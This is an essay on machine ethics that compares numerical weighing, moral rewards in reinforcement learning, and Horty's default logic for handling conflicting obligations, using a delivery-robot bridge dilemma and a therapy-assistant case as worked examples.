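The last column shows how accurate the network is before anyone estimates a weight. Knowing which facts are reasons, which options they favour and what cancels them is enough to get the right answer in roughly two thirds of cases. Alcaraz and colleagues credit good weights with 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy, but the gains in these figures are only 22 to 28 points. The researchers supplied the structure themselves. In practice they would have to get it from experts, which is much the same work as writing down default rules.

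The algorithm's resistance to noise is impressive but easy to overrate. Random errors largely cancel out because they don't favour any particular wrong weight, but human errors often fall in the same direction. If everyone who judges the cases undervalues privacy, for example, the algorithm would learn that bias. The experiments also can't show that human moral judgments fit a weighing model, since the hidden answers came from one. Alcaraz and colleagues say the framework is not ready for real applications and they have not tested it on real data.

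### Reasons that permit without requiring

Researchers have since questioned whether one number per reason is enough. In the doctoral thesis *From Metaethics to Machine Decisions*, Streit (2024) develops the weighing model further and also studies reasons that justify an act without requiring it. *A Principle-based Analysis for Numerical Balancing* (2024) defines several classes of operator for turning weights into verdicts and compares them by the general principles they satisfy.

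*Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalises a theory by the philosopher Chris Tucker that gives each reason two weights. The *justifying weight* is how strongly the reason counts towards making an act permissible, and the *requiring weight* is how strongly it counts towards making the alternatives impermissible. An option is permissible compared with another if its justifying weight is at least as great as the other's requiring weight, and permissible overall if this holds for every alternative.

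In Tucker's example, a child is trapped in a burning building. You can save the child and suffer severe burns, keep a promise to meet a friend at a café, or stand and watch. Avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 but no requiring weight. The child's life has 100 of each, and the promise has a requiring weight of 25.

Saving the child is permissible because its justifying weight of 100 exceeds the requiring weight of either alternative. Going to the café is also permissible, because avoiding the burns justifies not entering the building. Avoiding the burns likewise justifies watching rather than saving the child, but watching is impermissible because nothing justifies it over going to the café. Neither of those two options involves burns, so avoiding them can't justify breaking the promise, and nothing else does.

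On a single scale, a weight of 500 for avoiding burns would make saving the child wrong, and any weight below 100 would make saving the child obligatory if these were the only two reasons. A single ranking of two default rules has the same difficulty, because the stronger rule imposes an obligation. The remedy does not require numbers, since Streit uses a defeasible logic to give reasons the same two roles.

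### Moral value as a reward

The second numerical approach is more natural for anyone who already trains agents by reinforcement learning. If a robot can learn from rewards to deliver packages, it might also learn from them not to let people drown. But the robot might trade one goal off against the other and let someone drown to save a few minutes on a delivery.

Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proposed a way to rule this out in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021). Their method keeps the task and moral rewards separate at first, and then combines them with a weight that is just large enough. Dargasz gives the combined reward in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* as

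R = R₀ + w(R_N + R_E).

R₀ is the reward for the task, R_N is a penalty for violating moral requirements, R_E is a reward for praiseworthy acts, and w is the moral weight. An agent trained in the resulting *ethical environment* receives a single number, R, so any standard learning algorithm can train it.

Let V₀(π) be the expected total task reward of a policy π, and let V_M(π) be its expected total moral reward. A policy is *ethical-optimal* if no other policy has a higher moral value and, among the policies with the highest moral value, none does the task better. For an ethical-optimal policy π*, the weight has to satisfy

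w > (V₀(π) − V₀(π*)) / (V_M(π*) − V_M(π))

for every policy π with a lower moral value. The numerator is what the agent would gain on the task by behaving worse, and the denominator is the moral value it would lose. If w exceeds the largest of these ratios, no gain on the task can make up for the moral loss, and every policy that is optimal for R is ethical-optimal.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben are in the water, nobody is on the bridge, and each drowning reduces the moral reward by 5 units. The robot has three policies. Rescuing the nearer person hardly delays the delivery, but rescuing both takes a while.

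| Policy | Task value | Moral value | Total at w = 0.1 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at once | 10 | −10 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Rescue the nearer person | 9 | −5 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Rescue both | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Rescuing both people earns more than delivering at once only if the weight is above (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4, and more than rescuing one person only if it is above (9 − 6)/5 = 0.6. The weight must therefore exceed 0.6 for the robot to rescue both. At 0.5, the robot would rescue one person and leave the other to drown because the second rescue takes too long. At exactly 0.6, rescuing one and rescuing both tie.

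A weight of a million would also work in theory. But a learning agent has only rough estimates of these values, and a small relative error in a huge moral value could obscure the difference between a quick delivery and a slow one. This is a good reason to look for the smallest sufficient weight.

The guarantee depends on the task rewards. Doubling them raises the threshold to 1.2, and at a weight of 0.7 the best policy is then to rescue only one person. The designer has to recompute the weight and retrain the agent, which the moral shield makes unnecessary. The guarantee also covers only optimal policies, which an agent may not have if it has not finished learning or has learned badly.

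### Several values and single episodes

When the weight is above the threshold, morality always comes before the task, so the method uses numbers to reproduce a strict ranking of the two. Its successor, presented in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), makes the ranking explicit by handling several values in a fixed order. In the paper's example, an autonomous vehicle learns to respect safety, achievement (its progress on its own task) and comfort, and its behaviour depends on their order.

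Other researchers prefer to keep the rewards separate for longer. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends a separate objective for each value when people's values conflict, and *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a list of rewards to keep ethical trade-offs explicit. One can then discard any policy that is *Pareto-dominated*, meaning that another policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. But this rarely settles a hard case. None of the three policies in the table dominates another, so someone still has to rank or weight the objectives.

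A weight also controls only the average across episodes. An agent that harms one creature in each of ten episodes has the same average as an agent that harms ten in one episode and none in the other nine. If they also do equally well on the task, no weight can give the first agent a higher score than the second. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) argue that this matters because good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another.

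In one experiment, agents were trained to play Craftax, a survival game in which harmless animals are an easy source of food. An agent rewarded only for its score killed at least one such animal in 95% of episodes. The experiment then compared several ways to restrain the agent. One agent was rewarded for its score only while it stayed within a limit of one kill per episode, and it also received a small penalty for each kill. It exceeded the limit in 0.4% of about 2,400 episodes. An agent trained to keep its *average* number of kills within a limit exceeded one kill in 1.3% of episodes, and an agent with a small moral weight did so in 13.8%.

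The comparison with the weighted agent is less fair than it looks, because that agent killed more often on average in exchange for a slightly higher score (35.3 against 34.2). With a larger weight, its score fell to 32.9 and it averaged 1.18 kills in the worst tenth of its episodes, against 1.04 for the agent with the budget. The gap was larger in a second task, where the agents had to limit how much wood they harvested. The agent with the budget had more than one violation in 10% of episodes and the agent with the average limit in 55%, but one training run there collapsed.

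These results leave the guarantee intact for ethical environments where the agent can avoid every violation, because an average of zero violations means that no episode has any. They matter where some violations are unavoidable or the designer tolerates a few. The budget that worked best almost ranks the moral requirement above points, because within each episode points hardly count unless the agent has met that requirement.

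### Degrees, trade-offs and risk

The best argument for moral rewards is that they let a robot account for probabilities when moral considerations conflict. The weight w doesn't affect these conflicts because it multiplies all moral considerations equally. Suppose that a drowning subtracts 10 units of moral reward and that pushing someone off the bridge subtracts 3. If crossing gives the robot an even chance of saving a swimmer who would otherwise drown, the expected benefit is 5, and it should cross. If the chance is only one in five, the expected benefit is 2, and it should wait. With a fixed ranking, the robot would make the same choice in both cases.

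Rewards can also reflect degrees of harm. For example, a designer can penalize falling into warm, shallow water less than falling into an icy current. A default rule, however, is either triggered or not. The designer can add a label for icy water, or let the ranking depend on the chance of success, but must write another rule for each distinction and choose a cut-off at which the verdict changes.

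Weights have these advantages, but they require more moral judgments than a ranking does. Someone who believes that rescuing a drowning person is more important than not pushing somebody may not know how much more important. Penalties of 10 for a death and 3 for a push commit this person to the view that four pushes are worse than one death but three are not. The person may also need to put a number on each degree of cold. With a ranking, they can state what they believe without adding anything, but the ranking gives no answer, or a crude one, when the numbers matter.

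### Can a reward give a reason?

The main objection to moral rewards is that they don't explain why an act was right. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, observe that an agent trained on human feedback can offer no justification for an act except that "it maximized the reward", which is uninformative. They compare the parts of a reinforcement learning system with the categories philosophers use to describe what people ought to do.

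Rightness does not come in degrees, so a reward cannot measure how right an act is. It could perhaps represent the strength of a reason or an amount of goodness. But an act usually has several reasons for and against it, and a single reward function gives only one number for each act in a given state. Reasons also come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and Knoks and Slavkovik expect that they are not just numbers that can always be added up.

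Suppose a robot gains 6 units of reward for a rescue and loses 5 for pushing someone on the way. The net reward is 1, the same as it might get for holding a door open. The total doesn't show that in the first case someone has a serious complaint. In Horty's logic, one can still cite the defeated reason against pushing to explain why the robot should go back and help the person it pushed.

Knoks and Slavkovik apply their analysis to three proposals:

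- **Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016)** describe an agent that does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them, and that learns to ask first. Knoks and Slavkovik approve of the "true ethical utility function" in this design, because it gives moral terms something to refer to. But they object that the agent learns only one of the morally optimal policies, that it is moral only by accident, and that it has no goal besides acting morally.
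- **Noothigattu and colleagues (2019)** train one Pac-Man policy to score points and another to imitate demonstrations in which Pac-Man avoids eating ghosts. A third component decides which policy to follow at each moment. This agent does have a goal besides acting morally. However, the rewards inferred from the demonstrations mix game points with moral penalties, so Knoks and Slavkovik find no principled basis for calling any of its behaviour moral.
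- **Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2026)** come off best, because a separate reward for each value leaves room for different kinds of moral reason. But the order of their values is the same in every situation, and they count the agent's own achievement as a moral value. If achievement ranks above some other value, the agent learns to sacrifice a moral consideration to its task.

Knoks and Slavkovik's first objection seems a little harsh. They say the model implies that killing three people is morally best in the state where killing earns the higher reward. But they allow that this state may represent only a possibility that the agent has not yet ruled out. If so, giving killing a high value there does not endorse it. The objection to a fixed order is stronger, although it applies equally to the agents at the bridge. It does not apply to Horty's variable priorities.

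Someone who favours rewards can answer the general complaint by keeping the reward components separate after training. The robot in the table could then report that rescuing both people instead of one would lose 3 units of task value but prevent a drowning. This explains the choice better than a single total would. But it works only if the designers gave each kind of moral consideration its own reward, which is close to writing a list of reasons. Such an explanation also relies on expected results, so it is less suited to obligations that depend on the past, such as a promise.

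Knoks and Slavkovik claim only that an approach is more promising, other things being equal, if one can describe it in these terms, not that their test is decisive. They also distinguish between explaining why an agent ought to do something and explaining why the facts cited are reasons at all. That someone is drowning explains why the robot ought to attempt a rescue. Explaining why drowning is a reason requires a moral theory, and a utilitarian and a Kantian will explain it differently. Default rules provide only the first kind of explanation, and weights estimated from other people's judgments don't provide the second either.

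## What an agent ought to do when the ranking leaves a tie

A ranking leaves a tie whenever nobody has ranked the conflicting rules. This is likely to happen much more often than a tie between weighted options, which requires their totals to be exactly equal. The reasons may be equally strong or too different to compare, or the agent may not yet have learned which is stronger. Baum and colleagues describe a robot that hasn't learned this. In the bridge dilemma, its theory contains the same facts and the same wait and rescue rules as before, but the priority order is empty.

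Both rules are triggered in every scenario, as they were with the ranking, but now neither can defeat the other, so only a conflict can stop a rule from binding.

| Scenario S | Conflicted | Binding | S = Binding(S)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | None | Both rules | No |
| Wait rule only | Rescue rule | Wait rule | Yes |
| Rescue rule only | Wait rule | Rescue rule | Yes |
| Both rules | Both rules | None | No |

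There are two proper scenarios, one for each rule. The belief set of the first contains Wait and ¬Rescue, and the belief set of the second contains Rescue and ¬Wait. Both sets also contain the facts in W and the statement Wait ∨ Rescue, which means the robot does at least one of the two.

### Two readings of "ought"

Horty lists three responses to a theory with several belief sets. The reasoner can pick one arbitrarily, which he calls sensible but hard to codify as a relation between premises and conclusions. It can also be *credulous* and accept any conclusion found in at least one belief set, or *sceptical* and accept only those found in all of them.

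He calls credulity about beliefs "crazy", since it would make Nixon both a pacifist and not a pacifist. Credulity about obligations is less strange, because people often feel that they are under two obligations and can fulfil only one. Horty's book therefore develops two accounts of what an agent ought to do, all things considered:

- **Conflict account:** the agent ought to do Y if *at least one* belief set contains Y.
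- **Disjunctive account:** the agent ought to do Y if *every* belief set contains Y.

On the conflict account, the robot ought to wait and ought to rescue. It does not follow that the robot ought to do both, because no belief set contains Wait ∧ Rescue. On the disjunctive account, the robot ought to wait or rescue, but it has no obligation to do either one in particular.

The paper by Baum and colleagues swaps the names of these two definitions. In his review of the book, Thomason confirms that the account requiring only one supporting belief set is the one that allows moral conflicts. The slip doesn't affect their robot, because they say it follows the disjunctive account and their formula for its obligations is disjunctive in Horty's sense.

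Taken literally, both definitions also turn facts into obligations. Every belief set contains W, so if W includes the fact that someone is drowning, the definitions imply that someone ought to be drowning. A programmer should therefore apply them only to action types.

The two accounts differ on *agglomeration*, the principle that if you ought to do A and ought to do B, you ought to do both. This principle fails on the conflict account but holds on the disjunctive account, because everything obligatory on the disjunctive account belongs to the same consistent belief sets. On both accounts, an agent can only be obliged to do what is possible, and if you ought to do A, and A entails B, you ought to do B.

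A disjunctive obligation doesn't show that the agent is free to choose, because whatever an obligation entails is also obligatory. Suppose the rescue rule ranks higher, so that the robot ought to rescue. Rescue entails Wait ∨ Rescue, so the robot also ought to wait or rescue, as it does in a tie. A component that received only this disjunction might choose to wait when the robot ought to rescue. To avoid this, the programmer has to pass the proper scenarios themselves to the component.

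The disjunctive obligation also gives the robot very little guidance. When the robot is directly north of the occupied bridge, each of its six moves begins either a rescue or a wait, so the obligation rules out no first move. It does rule out some longer sequences, such as pushing the person off the bridge and then carrying on with the delivery.

### Whether obligations can conflict

Both accounts allow reasons to conflict. Nair notes in *Conflicting Reasons, Unconflicting ‘Ought’s* that this helps to explain why reasons are so popular in moral philosophy. Conflicting reasons promise to explain why an agent has to choose among incompatible options that each have something in their favor, and how the competition among these reasons determines what the agent ought to do. When the competition ends in a tie, it is unclear what the agent ought to do.

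Bas van Fraassen, in *Values and the Heart's Command* (1973), showed how obligations could conflict without producing a contradiction. He scores each possible outcome by the set of imperatives in force that it fulfils. A ought to be the case if there is an outcome with A whose score is not included in the score of any outcome without A.

At the bridge, waiting fulfils only the imperative to wait, rescuing fulfils only the imperative to rescue, and pushing past to deliver the package fulfils neither. The robot can fulfil the imperative to wait only by waiting, so it ought to wait. By the same reasoning, it ought to rescue. But it cannot do both, so it is not obliged to do both.

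Van Fraassen wanted to allow some combining of obligations. Suppose you are told to honour your father or your mother, and also not to honour your mother. It seems to follow that you ought to honour your father, though neither imperative alone requires this. His definition gives this result because honouring only your father fulfils both imperatives, while any outcome in which you don't honour him fulfils at most one.

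In the 1990s Horty derived van Fraassen's obligations from Reiter's logic by writing each imperative as a default rule that is always triggered. An act is then obligatory if some extension contains it. The two rules about parents are compatible, so a single scenario can contain both, and its belief set includes the statement that you honour your father. The wait rule and the rescue rule never occur together in a proper scenario, so their conclusions don't combine. The account of conflicts in Horty's later book extends this idea to rules with premises and a ranking.

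One argument that moral conflicts are real is that people regret what they did not do, even when they think they chose well. Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that an obligation you didn't fulfil can still apply to you, whereas you have no reason to keep one of two conflicting beliefs once you discover it is false.

This argument doesn't show that both obligations held all things considered. Ross's promise-breaker also feels compunction, even though the duty to keep the promise was clearly outweighed, so an outweighed reason is enough to explain the feeling.

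Ties provide a better argument. In an example by Ruth Barcan Marcus, identical twins are in danger and you can save only one. Neither twin's claim is weaker, so it is hard to say that either obligation is overridden. Marcus also denied that such cases show that our moral rules are inconsistent. She imagined a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. Two players might get through a whole deck without a conflict, but the rules conflict if one player turns up a red ace and the other a black two. Likewise, the rules at the bridge are consistent with each other until W includes the fact that the robot can't both wait and rescue.

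The standard argument against real conflicts uses agglomeration, which implies that if the robot ought to wait and ought to rescue, then it ought to do both. The argument also assumes that the robot can do whatever it ought to do. Since it can't do both, it can't have both obligations. The argument is valid, but it won't persuade someone who accepts the conflict account, because they already reject agglomeration. Thomason thinks Horty shows convincingly that the arguments against conflicting obligations fail, and that both accounts are viable.

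A more practical objection is that people want to know what they ought to do, all things considered, so that they can decide, and "you ought to wait and you ought to rescue" doesn't help them do that. The conflict account also implies that the robot does something wrong whatever it chooses. A moral judge who held this view could find fault with either choice. Baum and colleagues rule this out for their automated judge by assuming that its rules never yield inconsistent obligations.

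I think the disjunctive account leaves out less in the twins case than its critics suggest. On this account, you ought to save one of the twins, but the other twin's danger is still a reason to act, because the rule for that twin was triggered and nothing defeated it. This can explain why you owe the family an explanation, without implying that you acted wrongly.

*A logic for default deontic reasoning*, published in December 2025, supports credulity for a different reason. It describes a credulous agent as one that accepts as many individually consistent beliefs as possible. It calls this attitude "not merely permissible but necessary" for reasoning about norms, because a sceptic would rule out viable obligations too early. The paper makes this claim briefly in its introduction, and its main results concern a proof system for credulous reasoning, so they don't settle whether scepticism is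 a mistake.

The claim seems too strong in the bridge case. A sceptical robot has no separate obligation to wait or to rescue, but both acts are permissible and it must do one of them. A much worse problem would arise if the robot kept only the *rules* that all proper scenarios share. There are none, so it would have no obligation at all and could push the person into the water to deliver its package. The disjunctive account therefore depends on accepting a conclusion that no single rule supports in every scenario.

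### Floating conclusions

A *floating conclusion* is one that every belief set contains, but for different and incompatible reasons. In an example that Horty discusses, Nixon's being a Quaker suggests that he is a dove, and his being a Republican suggests that he is a hawk. Suppose that doves and hawks are both politically extreme. We can't tell which Nixon is, but both belief sets contain the conclusion that he is extreme.

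We can be sceptical here in two ways. The first is to accept only the conclusions of arguments that appear in every scenario, so we believe that Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, and nothing more. The second is to work out the conclusions of each scenario and accept the ones they all share, so we also believe that he is extreme. The disjunctive account uses the second method.

Horty reports that most researchers accept floating conclusions. Matthew Ginsberg was certain that Nixon should count as extreme. Lynn Andrea Stein argued that a theory that tracks arguments must either accept one of the disputed arguments, which would be unsound, or reject them all and lose a conclusion that is true on every alternative.

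In Horty's counterexample, your elderly parents have half a million dollars each. You want to put down a large deposit on a yacht, but you will lose the deposit if you don't inherit at least half a million in time to pay the balance. Your brother says that he will inherit your father's money and you will inherit your mother's. Your sister says that she will inherit your mother's money and you will inherit your father's. Both siblings are reliable, but they can't both be right.

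Each sibling's statement supports one proper scenario, and you inherit half a million in both. Under the disjunctive method, you should therefore conclude that you will inherit the money. Horty thinks you shouldn't rely on this conclusion. The siblings contradict each other about both parents, so perhaps neither knows what is in the wills. In his similar military example, one spy says that the enemy is retreating over the mountains and only pretending to retreat along the river, and another spy says the opposite. It would be rash to advance just because they agree that the enemy is retreating.

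He argues that accepting a floating conclusion is like reasoning by cases. If B and C each imply A, we can conclude A only given that B or C is true. Similarly, to accept what all the belief sets share, we need to assume that one of them is entirely right. That assumption is sometimes reasonable, but in other cases they might all be wrong.

Horty also presents an example from Prakken in which the conclusion seems reasonable. Brygt Rykkje was born in Holland, which suggests that he is Dutch, but he has a Norwegian name, which suggests that he is Norwegian. If people of both nationalities like ice skating, he presumably does too. Horty leaves open how to tell when such a conclusion is reasonable.

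We can decide the bridge case without a general answer. In the yacht case, each statement is evidence that the other speaker is mistaken. But someone being on the bridge is no evidence against someone drowning, or vice versa. The two rules conflict because the bridge is narrow, which gives us no reason to doubt either rule. So the robot can accept that it ought to wait or rescue.

An agent should be more careful when its obligations conflict because its sources disagree about the facts. Suppose one doctor diagnoses a patient with one illness and prescribes drug A, while another diagnoses a different illness and prescribes drug B. Neither drug is safe with the patient's current medication, so every proper scenario implies that the patient should stop that medication. But if both diagnoses are wrong, stopping it could harm the patient. The agent should get a third opinion before acting on the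 conclusion the two scenarios share.

### Drawing lots at every step

Neither account determines which act the robot should choose. Thomason makes a similar point about planning. An agent's intentions have to be specific, and what all its alternative plans have in common is unlikely to be a coherent plan, so neither a sceptical nor a credulous approach seems appropriate, and the agent has to choose among the plans.

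Baum and colleagues' robot picks one of the proper scenarios at random. It then fulfils all the obligations in that scenario, as the disjunctive account requires.

Choosing at random is easiest to defend when two people have equal claims, since a fair draw gives each the same chance. It is harder to defend when the robot hasn't yet learned the ranking. A random choice may then produce feedback that breaks the tie, which is a sensible way to learn in a simulation but not when real people are in the water.

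The robot can't tell these cases apart, because its order leaves the rules unranked in both. A designer can sometimes tell whether two reasons are exactly equal by adding something small to one side. Suppose the person on the bridge is carrying a phone that the water would ruin. If the reasons to wait and to rescue were exactly equal before, the phone should make waiting the better choice. If the phone seems too trivial to decide the case, the reasons were probably hard to compare rather than equal, or the designer hasn't thought enough about which is stronger.

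The published algorithm also has a technical problem. The random choice is inside the main loop, so the robot chooses again at every step. Suppose the person is far along a long bridge, so the robot needs several steps to reach them. If both scenarios are equally likely and the tie lasts, the robot follows the rescue scenario for three steps in a row with probability (1/2)³ = 1/8, and the wait scenario with the same probability. In the remaining three quarters of cases, it switches at least once. These probabilities are calculated from the algorithm. Baum and colleagues don't report them or state the odds of the draw.

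Switching between scenarios can defeat the purpose of both rules. A robot that starts across the bridge and then turns back has delayed the rescue and failed to keep off the bridge. Its whole sequence of moves may comply with neither scenario, even though each move complied with the one the robot had chosen at that step.

Repeated draws also favour acts that can't be undone. Suppose instead that the person is on the bridge field directly in front of the robot and needs five more steps to get out of the way, while the swimmer stays afloat throughout. The robot waits the whole time only if it draws the wait scenario five times in a row. If the odds are again even at each draw, the probability of this is 1/32, or about 3%. In the other 97% of cases, the robot steps forward at some point and pushes the person off.

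The robot should draw once and keep the result until one of the rules is no longer triggered, the two acts become compatible, or someone changes the ranking. It would then wait in half of such cases. Its policy chooses moves from the current state alone, so that state must include the result of the draw.

### Letting the task module choose

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* deals with ties differently. In its Case 4, a patient tells the therapy assistant that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves, and that they do not want the assistant to intervene. This triggers both the reporting rule and the wish rule, which are not ranked against each other.

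The Moral Module therefore lists two permissible action types: reporting the risk and following the patient's wish. The Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, chooses between them. According to the paper, it might base the choice on the effects on its own objective, how likely the patient is to carry out the plan, and whether an intervention would succeed.

This has an advantage over drawing lots, because the last two considerations matter morally. If the patient is almost certainly serious and the emergency services are nearby, the assistant should not leave the decision to chance. A language model may be able to make such estimates even without written rules for them.

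But the assistant's own objective is a bad reason to choose either option. If its developers trained it to keep patients satisfied, it might follow the wish because patients dislike being reported. The tie also brings back the flattening problem that GRACE was meant to solve, because a single opaque module decides on both moral and practical grounds. The Guard can't correct this, because both options are on its list of permissible actions.

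The patient can also create the tie simply by asking the assistant not to intervene, which allows it to stay silent about a risk it would otherwise have to report. People who intend to hurt themselves may well ask others not to interfere, so the tie would arise in exactly the cases for which the overseer introduced the reporting rule.

The tie also affects the patient's privacy. The reporting rule ranks above the privacy rule, so on Horty's simple definition it defeats the privacy rule in both scenarios, including the one where the assistant does not report. If the assistant follows the wish, it has no obligation to keep the patient's location private, although nothing it is doing requires it to reveal the location. On the refined definition, the scenario with the wish rule also contains the privacy rule, so the assistant has to follow the wish and keep the location private.

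To make this method defensible, the designers should restrict what the module may consider in a tie. It could compare the likely harms first and use its own objective only if that comparison doesn't break the tie. It should also record which consideration broke the tie, so that an overseer can object to it. For a case as serious as this one, the assistant could refer the tie to a human on duty if someone can answer before the patient reaches the park.

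## Where the rules and their ranking come from

Horty's logic takes the rules and their ranking as given, so someone has to supply them. A programmer can write the norms down before the robot starts work. Alternatively, people can correct the robot case by case and let it build its own reason theory from their corrections. (Alcaraz and colleagues also learn from cases, but they estimate weights.)

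### Norms written in advance

Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Agata Ciabattoni and Guido Governatori presented the normative supervisor, the filter that checks an agent's moves against fixed rules, in 2021 and followed it with a second paper in 2022. The supervisor's norms are written in defeasible deontic logic, where rules about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden can have exceptions and can outrank each other. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* mentions one of the supervisor's test cases, a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man in which the player must not eat ghosts.

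The best argument for writing norms in advance is that people can check them before the robot can hurt anyone. At the bridge there are only five situations to check: neither fact holds, only the first holds, only the second holds, both hold and the robot can fulfil both duties, or both hold and it can't. Baum and colleagues go through the situations in which at least one fact holds and confirm that their two ranked rules always give exactly one proper scenario. A robot that starts with no rules will ignore the first drowning person it meets, and people can correct it only afterwards.

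However, this check covers only situations the labels can describe, so it won't reveal that the programmer forgot about people who faint on the bridge. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* objects that a fixed set of rules has to capture the full moral complexity of its setting from the start, which is hardly possible for general-purpose systems. Dargasz adds that the supervisor only enforces constraints. It can stop an agent from eating ghosts but has no component that takes over and carries out a rescue.

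She also objects that the supervisor commits its designers to a deontological theory, which judges acts by whether they conform to rules rather than by their consequences. This seems unfair, because the objection would also apply to her own agent, which decides by ranked rules that don't mention consequences. A designer could write the wait rule, the rescue rule and their ranking into the supervisor's norms almost unchanged. The two designs differ more in when people write the rules and how they can change them later.

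Some of the same researchers are now trying to reduce the work of writing norms. WWTF, a Viennese research fund, describes a project called AXAIS, led by Ciabattoni, Horty and the AI researcher Mateis. They aim to automatically translate large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that AI systems can apply and explain. They also want to derive complex norms from simple decisions, as lawyers do when they argue from earlier cases.

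### How a decision ranks reasons

In common-law countries, past decisions bind later courts. But later courts may narrow the rule from an earlier decision when a new case differs in some important way, so it is unclear how the rule binds them. Horty proposes that a decision ranks the reasons in the case. The reason the court relied on outranks the reasons that favored the losing side, and later decisions must be consistent with this ranking.

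*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) represents a precedent in Horty's model as a triple (s, X, x), where s is the set of relevant facts, called *factors*, X is the court's reason, and x is the outcome. The reason is a set of factors that all favour x. The decision ranks X above every set of factors in s that favours the opposite outcome. It also ranks X combined with any other factors favouring x above those opposing sets, since extra support can't weaken the winning side. A collection of precedents is inconsistent if it ranks some set of factors Y above another set Z and also Z above Y.

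Here is an example at the bridge, with two factors for crossing and two for waiting:

- **For crossing:** someone is drowning (Drowning), and they are close to the far end of the bridge (Near).
- **For waiting:** someone is on the bridge (OnBridge), and that person cannot swim (NonSwimmer).

In the first case, the facts are OnBridge, Drowning and Near. The judge decides that the robot should cross because someone is drowning. This decision ranks {Drowning} above {OnBridge}.

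In the second case, the facts are OnBridge, NonSwimmer and Drowning. The judge wants the robot to wait. The judge can't give OnBridge alone as the reason, because that would rank {OnBridge} above {Drowning} and contradict the first decision. But the judge can give OnBridge and NonSwimmer together. This ranks {OnBridge, NonSwimmer} above {Drowning}, which is consistent with the first decision because nobody on the bridge in that case was known to be unable to swim. Lawyers call this *distinguishing* the earlier case.

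The two decisions settle only some later cases. If the facts of the second case recur, the robot has to wait. If the swimmer is also near the far end, the judge can decide either way, because neither precedent compares {Drowning, Near} with {OnBridge, NonSwimmer}.

The reason a judge gives affects which later cases a precedent applies to. In the first case, the judge named only Drowning, so the decision also applies when the swimmer is further away. If the judge had given no specific reason, the robot could have treated all the factors for crossing as the reason, which Horty calls the *result model*. The decision would then have ranked only {Drowning, Near} above {OnBridge}, leaving open a case with a more distant swimmer. Naming a reason therefore lets the robot learn more from each case, but naming the wrong one also affects more cases.

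In *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022), Ilaria Canavotto and Horty apply this approach to machines. People decide individual cases, and the machine builds up its norms from their decisions, so nobody has to write a complete set first. Baum and colleagues cite the paper as the inspiration for their own learning method.

### Learning from a moral judge

The robot of Baum and colleagues starts with no rules and no ranking. After each move, a moral judge either says nothing or names an obligation φ that the robot violated and a reason X for it. Suppose S* is the scenario that the robot had accepted when it made the move. It then updates its reason theory in two steps:

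1. Add the rule X → φ, unless the theory already contains it.
2. Rank this rule above every rule in S*.

The robot can get from an empty theory to the ranking "rescue outranks wait" with two verdicts.

| Situation | Scenario S* | What the robot does | Verdict | Change to the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is on the bridge | Empty | Steps onto the bridge | Wait, because OnBridge | Adds the wait rule |
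| Someone on the bridge blocks the way to a swimmer | Wait rule | Waits | Rescue, because Drowning | Adds the rescue rule and ranks it above the wait rule |

Baum and colleagues describe a slower way to learn the ranking, in which the robot learns both rules separately before it meets the dilemma. It then chooses at random between waiting and rescuing. If it chooses the rescue, the judge does not object and the robot learns nothing about the ranking. It ranks the rescue rule higher only after it has waited and the judge has objected.

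Either way, the robot learns only from its mistakes. Outside a simulation, it should therefore start with some rules, as Dargasz suggests.

This method is simpler than Horty's model of precedent. The judge can name only one label as the reason. In the second precedent above, the judge could still cite NonSwimmer alone, and the robot would rank the rule NonSwimmer → Wait above the rescue rule. But if two facts matter only in combination, someone has to create a label for the combination first. The robot also never checks whether a new verdict is consistent with the earlier ones.

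### When two rules outrank each other

Suppose a judge has taught the robot to rank rescue above waiting. In the next dilemma the robot attempts the rescue, and a different judge says it should have waited because someone was on the bridge. The robot already has the wait rule, so it only updates the ranking. S* contains the rescue rule, so the robot ranks the wait rule above it. The algorithm never removes a comparison, so each rule now outranks the other.

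In the dilemma, both rules are triggered in every scenario, and W excludes doing both acts. Since each rule now outranks the other, each defeats the other. Neither Baum and colleagues nor Dargasz works this out, but it follows from their definitions.

| Scenario S | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | S = Binding(S)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | None | Both rules | None | Yes |
| Wait rule only | Rescue rule | Both rules | None | No |
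| Rescue rule only | Wait rule | Both rules | None | No |
| Both rules | Both rules | Both rules | None | No |

The empty scenario is the only proper one, so the robot recognises neither duty and its shield allows all six moves. If the bridge is the quickest route for the delivery, the robot pushes the person into the water, ignores the swimmer and delivers its package. Horty's refined definition of defeat gives the same result. With no ranking, the robot would at least have accepted one of the two duties at each step.

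Further verdicts of the same kind can't repair this. If a judge now says that the robot should have attempted the rescue because someone was drowning, the robot already has that rule, and ranking it above everything in S* changes nothing because S* is empty. Oddly, the judge could restore the duty by citing the same fact under another label, such as PersonInNeed. The robot would then add the rule PersonInNeed → Rescue, which no other rule outranks, and would again be required to attempt the rescue.

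Baum and colleagues leave the problem of inconsistent feedback to future research. For their first implementation, they planned an automated judge that gives only consistent feedback. Section 5.2 of Dargasz's thesis follows this plan. It describes several judges, each with its own hand-written reason theory, but only one of them taught the agent in the experiments. The section gives no procedure for handling contradictory verdicts.

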